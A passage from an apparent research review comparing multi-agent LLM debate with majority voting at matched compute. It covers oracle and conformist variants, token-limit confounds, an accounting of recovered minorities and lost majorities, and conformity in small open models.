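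This is good evidence that average accuracy on that benchmark barely changes. It is weaker evidence for the model, because the theorem applies to each question separately and the test averages over all of them. For example, agents might begin with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4 in the right answers to a benchmark's two questions. If they always adopted the more likely answer, their beliefs would go to 1 and 0. The average would stay at 0.5, even though neither belief behaved like a martingale. Estornell and Liu's theory predicts roughly this kind of conformity. Distinguishing the two accounts would require tracking individual questions.

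### Three attempts to tilt the debate

If ordinary debate has no drift, a designer has to add one by encouraging corrections or preventing subversions. Choi and colleagues tried three modified debates, which they call oracle, conformist and follower, with Qwen2.5-7B.

In the oracle version, an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate, while agents with wrong answers continue to revise. Over five rounds of fully connected debate, this raised average accuracy across the seven benchmarks to 82.9%, from 70.8% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for the plain vote. The method requires the true answer, so it can only be used to estimate how much accuracy would improve if agents stopped switching from right answers to wrong ones.

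The oracle gives a generous estimate because an agent under its rule gets several tries and keeps its first correct answer. An agent that guessed independently each time, with a 60% chance of being right, would succeed at least once in three tries 94% of the time without reading anyone's argument. On HH-RLHF, the oracle's best score was 66.0%, against 48.7% for the vote, but the dataset has only two options, and random switching between them could produce much of that gain. The oracle also did not always beat voting, although the paper claims it did. On arithmetic, it scored 94% after five rounds, while the vote scored 99%. Agents locked into the correct answer can still be outvoted if the others settle on one wrong answer.

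The two practical versions use the majority answer as a substitute for the truth. In the conformist version, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. In the follower version, each agent adopts the previous majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise generates a new answer. After five fully connected rounds, conformist debate averaged 75.2% and follower debate 75.8%, about four to five points better than ordinary debate. Neither beat plain voting's 76.9% in any of the layouts and lengths tested. The best setting reached about 76.3%, close enough to voting that the difference could be noise, but it needed extra rounds of generation.

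A rule that pulls agents toward the vote should produce roughly this result. Most of the improvement came from the benchmarks where ordinary debate had lowered accuracy the most. After five rounds, arithmetic accounted for two thirds of the follower version's gain and GSM8K for nearly a quarter.

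## Do later studies agree, and when does debate beat a vote?

Later studies mostly agree that debate does no better than a majority vote with the same budget, at least for small and mid-sized models on questions with short answers. But some find that agents correct more mistakes than the neutral model of Choi and colleagues predicts, and a few report that debate does slightly better than a vote.

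### Nine answers, with and without a debate

Ferreira and colleagues ran the broadest test, using 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters and 100 questions per task. In each debate, three copies of a model answered independently and then revised their answers twice, giving nine answers in total. The control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Average accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

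| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on every task except arithmetic, where most models were already near 100%. It never clearly beat the vote, which led by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA and tied elsewhere. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debating agents also have to read one another's answers, so debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

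These results support the main finding of "Debate or Vote" but not its account of what happens inside a debate. Agents switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%, so their average accuracy rose. Under the paper's martingale account, it should have stayed the same on average. The rise alone does not show that the agents used good judgement, because adopting the majority answer can also raise accuracy.

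One round of debate also improved the group's vote, from 84.6% to 87.2% across ten teams of three different models. Later rounds added almost nothing. But a vote over three answers is easy to beat, because when all three differ, the first readable answer wins. Adding more independent answers would also have improved the vote.

A larger experiment made that comparison with 80 such teams. Debate scored 88.4%, and a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models scored 89.4%. The gap was 1.04 points (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61) and was nearly the same on a second set of questions. Zhang, Cui and colleagues had found that mixing models improves debate, but voting gives the same benefit without discussion. Giving more weight to the votes of more accurate models increased the vote's lead to 1.35 points.

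Teams of three strong models were an exception, scoring 0.4 points higher with debate than with a vote, while teams of one middling and two weak models scored 2.9 points lower with debate. The strong teams' lead is tiny and could be chance, since with ten types of team compared, one might come out slightly ahead by luck.

Personas did not help either. Choi and colleagues had found a hint that they might, but debates with personas averaged 81.9% over the four tasks, against 84.4% without them. The personas included a Zen master who speaks in koans, so the result is a poor test of relevant roles, such as a doctor for medical questions.

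### Token limits can decide the winner

Ferreira and colleagues found that the overflowing transcripts, which had at first made debate look worse than voting, came from five models that write very long reasoning. In the worst cases, more than 93% of the final replies were empty. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B's debate score rose from 24% to 82% when the context window increased from about 16,000 tokens to 131,000.

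Another error had the opposite effect, giving debate a 3.2-point lead over the vote on GPQA. Eight reasoning models were limited to 4,096 tokens per reply instead of the intended 40,960. Many independent answers ran out of tokens before concluding, while debating agents could build on their peers' answers and finish sooner. With the full limit, the vote scored 54.9% and debate 54.3%, which is a tie.

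### Counting the cost of reading

Comparing debate and voting at the same number of answers favours debate, because it leaves out the tokens that agents use to read each other's answers. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) counted every token instead. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Debate scored 56.7%, while a vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens. The margin of error is about five points either way, so the test rules out a large advantage for debate but not a small one.

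In the same experiment, agents in a placebo condition read messages about a different question and scored 55.0%, so relevant arguments helped little more than irrelevant ones, if at all. Debate also made agreement less trustworthy, because all five agents ended on the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) found that the best method depends on how much computing time is allowed. It tested the larger Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and compared methods at equal estimated computing time. Voting did best up to about three times the computing time of one answer. With up to about 20 times, the best vote scored 68.7%, the best debate 70.0%, and the best "mixture-of-agents" 71.4%. In a mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model answer,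 further layers of copies read those answers and write new ones, and a last copy writes the final answer.

Debate's 1.3-point lead is weak evidence, because each score has a margin of error of about three points and is the best of several settings. Still, there is a good reason to expect such a pattern. Voting levelled off at about ten answers, since more samples only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more votes won't correct it, but discussion might.

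Model size may also matter. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test with the 8B model, mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens. Perhaps only the 70B model can judge the answers it reads, although the two studies also used different settings and measured resource use differently.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) presents a theory in which each agent has a fixed token budget, so the tokens it uses to read its peers' answers are unavailable for its own reasoning. Under this assumption, debate can beat voting only if the peers' answers raise the accuracy an agent could reach with unlimited reasoning.

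### Recovered minorities and lost majorities

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, report a larger lead for debate. They compared four agents after three debate rounds, which produced 16 answers in total, with a vote over 20 independent answers. With Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.79% over eight sets of questions, and voting averaged 71.58%. With OLMo-3-7B, another small open model, debate scored 60.12% and voting scored 58.24%.

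Most of debate's lead over voting with Qwen comes from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without that set, debate averages 78.33% and voting 77.52%, a gap of 0.8 points. The moral scores also look unreliable. Zhao and colleagues repeated the debate on those questions five times, but not the vote, and debate averaged 67.7% with little variation between runs.

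The averages also give a set of 60 questions the same weight as one of 739. If every question counts equally, debate gets 33 more questions right than voting out of 1,685 with Qwen, and eight more with OLMo. Eleven of Qwen's 33 are from GPQA, where each reply was limited to 4,096 tokens. The same limit gave debate a false lead in the study by Ferreira and colleagues. Counting the unfinished first answers would show whether the limit also gave debate a false lead here.

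The most useful part of *When Debate Helps* is its accounting, which splits the questions into three groups according to the agents' first answers:

$$A_{\text{debate}} - A_{\text{vote}} = h\,r + u\,n - v\,\ell$$

The vote is right on a share $v$ of questions, and debate gets a fraction $\ell$ of these wrong. The vote is wrong on a share $h$ even though at least one agent has the right answer, and debate corrects a fraction $r$ of these. No agent has the right answer on the remaining share $u$, and debate finds it for a fraction $n$ of these.

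In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues made slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B and chose four that tended to get different questions right. The first vote, taken before the debate, was right on 217 of 300 questions. On 35 others the vote was wrong but a minority of the copies had the right answer, and on the remaining 48 none did. Debate corrected 16 of the 35 and two of the 48, but changed six of the 217 from right to wrong. The net gain was 12 questions, or four percentage points.

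The vote was right about six times as often as a minority was, so losing one in 37 correct majority answers would cancel the gain from recovering one in six correct minority answers. Debate on easy questions can therefore lose many more correct answers than it can recover. On the competition problems in MATH500, OLMo agents had a correct minority answer on 3 to 6% of questions, yet every type of team was less accurate after debate than in its first vote.

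The formula holds for any procedure that revises a set of answers, so it can show where a gain comes from but not why it occurs. It can also overstate the opportunity. Four random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 68% of the time, about as often as four Qwen agents' answers did on GPQA, so some of those "right minorities" were probably luck.

This experiment compares debate with a vote over the same four first answers, which takes much less computation. Debate does seem to improve accuracy over that vote. Zhao and colleagues used a judge to break tied votes both before and after the debate. Over five benchmarks, accuracy was 76.5% with the judge alone and 78.5% after three debate rounds, so breaking ties cannot account for the gain. However, the older Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing from debating, as the neutral model predicts.

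If recoveries and losses fall on different questions, a system could use debate only on the questions where it helps. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tried to identify those questions from three independent answers. Debate beat voting only slightly on average, because many of its wins and losses cancelled out. The method could find questions where debate did no harm, but not those where it helped.

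### What can break the balance

In the neutral model, right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. Zhao and colleagues tested this by showing an agent either correct or wrong reasoning from another agent, with the answer removed. Both versions were the same length. They measured how much each version changed the agent's odds of giving the right answer.

Correct reasoning moved the agents further toward the right answer than wrong reasoning moved them away from it, whereas an agent that believed everything would move equally far in either case. This held for Qwen3-4B and OLMo on both sets of questions, and every 95% interval excluded zero. With 50 debates per combination of model and question set, the size of the effect is uncertain, but this is direct evidence that the content of an argument matters and not only the number of agents behind it.

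Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, give a theorem in which debate beats the first vote. They build on Estornell and Liu's model, in which agents infer the idea behind a question from the answers they read. The key condition is that at least one first answer fits the right idea better than it fits any wrong idea, so that other agents can recognise it.

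That condition is too weak to guarantee an improvement. Suppose one answer doubles the odds of the right idea and four others each double the odds of the same wrong idea. Under the paper's update rule, the five answers together shift the odds eight to one toward the wrong idea. To outweigh the wrong answers, the right one has to be much more convincing than each of them, which the theorem does not guarantee.

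The results were mixed in experiments where models evaluated answers or solved reasoning problems. On BIG-Bench, JudgeBench and LLMBar, debate beat the majority vote in nine of 12 pairings of model and benchmark. Its effect ranged from a gain of 4.1 points for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to a loss of 7.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The theorem compares debate with a vote over the same agents' first answers, so it does not address whether a vote over more answers would do as well with the same amount of computation. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) calls this theorem and the martingale result complementary. The two are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what agents learn from one another.

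Zhu and colleagues try to give the right answer an advantage in two ways. The first is to sample a larger pool of answers and start the debate from a subset with as many different answers as possible. This makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer, but it discards how common each answer was in the pool. If seven of ten sampled answers are right and the other three are all different, a varied set of four contains one right answer and three wrong ones. Agents that only count answers would do worse starting from that set. The supporting proof excludes this problem because it assumes that more distinct answers never reduce the chance of success.

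The other change is to have agents state their confidence and to train them to do it accurately. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $w$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the training reward is proportional to

$$z \log w + (1-z)\log(1-w)$$

An agent that is right 70% of the time gets the highest average reward by stating a confidence of 0.7. A second reward, for correct final answers, trains agents to use one another's confidence.

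Zhu and colleagues report that their methods consistently beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. However, their methods used more compute than the vote, which used only as many answers as there were agents. Starting with varied answers requires a larger pool to choose from, and the debate then adds further rounds. A vote weighted by the same confidence scores would be a stricter control, since it could use much of the same information without a debate.

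### Majorities can suppress the right answer

Even a convincing argument has to overcome agents' tendency to side with the majority. In a controlled study of logic problems cited by Zhu and colleagues, Wu, Li and Li (2025) argue that agents struggle to recognise and disregard poor contributions. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found strong conformity among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each agent correct its own answers independently, and was no more accurate. Conformity was highest in a preliminary test with a 32-billion-parameter model, which counts against the idea that larger models resist it.

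Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a case where voting is bound to do badly, because each agent has only part of the evidence. Five agents chose among four candidates. All five saw the same four facts, which favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further facts, which favoured the right one. The agents had to share those further facts for the group to have all the evidence.

Debate scored 18.2%, while a vote with nearly the same token budget scored 1.0%. Both were below the 25% expected from guessing and far below the 92.5% scored by a single agent with all the facts. Every agent mentioned all of its private facts on only 6% of questions. An agent that favoured the wrong candidate changed its mind 4% of the time when its four peers all favoured that candidate too, compared with 63% when their messages were about other questions.

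Majorities held less firmly in the debates that Ferreira and colleagues ran. Groups of identical agents overturned 43% of wrong initial majorities, and teams of different models overturned 64%. Every agent saw the whole question, so a dissenter could argue from evidence the others could check.

### Open-ended tasks, agentic work and stronger models

There is little evidence on tasks that need more than a short answer. Ferreira and colleagues had agents write biographies of 40 computer scientists, and judge models checked the claims against reference articles. Of the claims the judges could verify, 55.6% were right after debate, compared with 64.6% in a pool of nine independent biographies. But a single independent biography scored only 54.6%, and pooling more drafts from the same model should not make their claims ten percentage points more accurate. How the pool was scored probably explains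 part of its lead over debate, so that lead is weak evidence that debate harms factual writing.

For agentic work, where models use tools over many steps, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 18 comparisons on software and command-line tasks from an earlier study. Teams with a central coordinator averaged 4.2 points below a single agent with the same limit on steps, though they scored higher in five of the 18. The teams did not debate and the baseline was not a vote, so the result is only indirect evidence on whether debate beats a vote.

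None of the matched-budget tests above used a frontier model of 2026. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models, arguing that a frontier model near a benchmark's ceiling leaves debate nothing to improve. Harder questions would avoid that problem and allow tests of stronger models, which may be better at telling a good argument from a bad one. The results for their largest model, Llama-4-Scout, weakly suggest this. Its debates with personas beat the nine-answer vote by four questions out of 100 on MMLU and by two on CommonsenseQA, though they call this an anecdote, not a trend.
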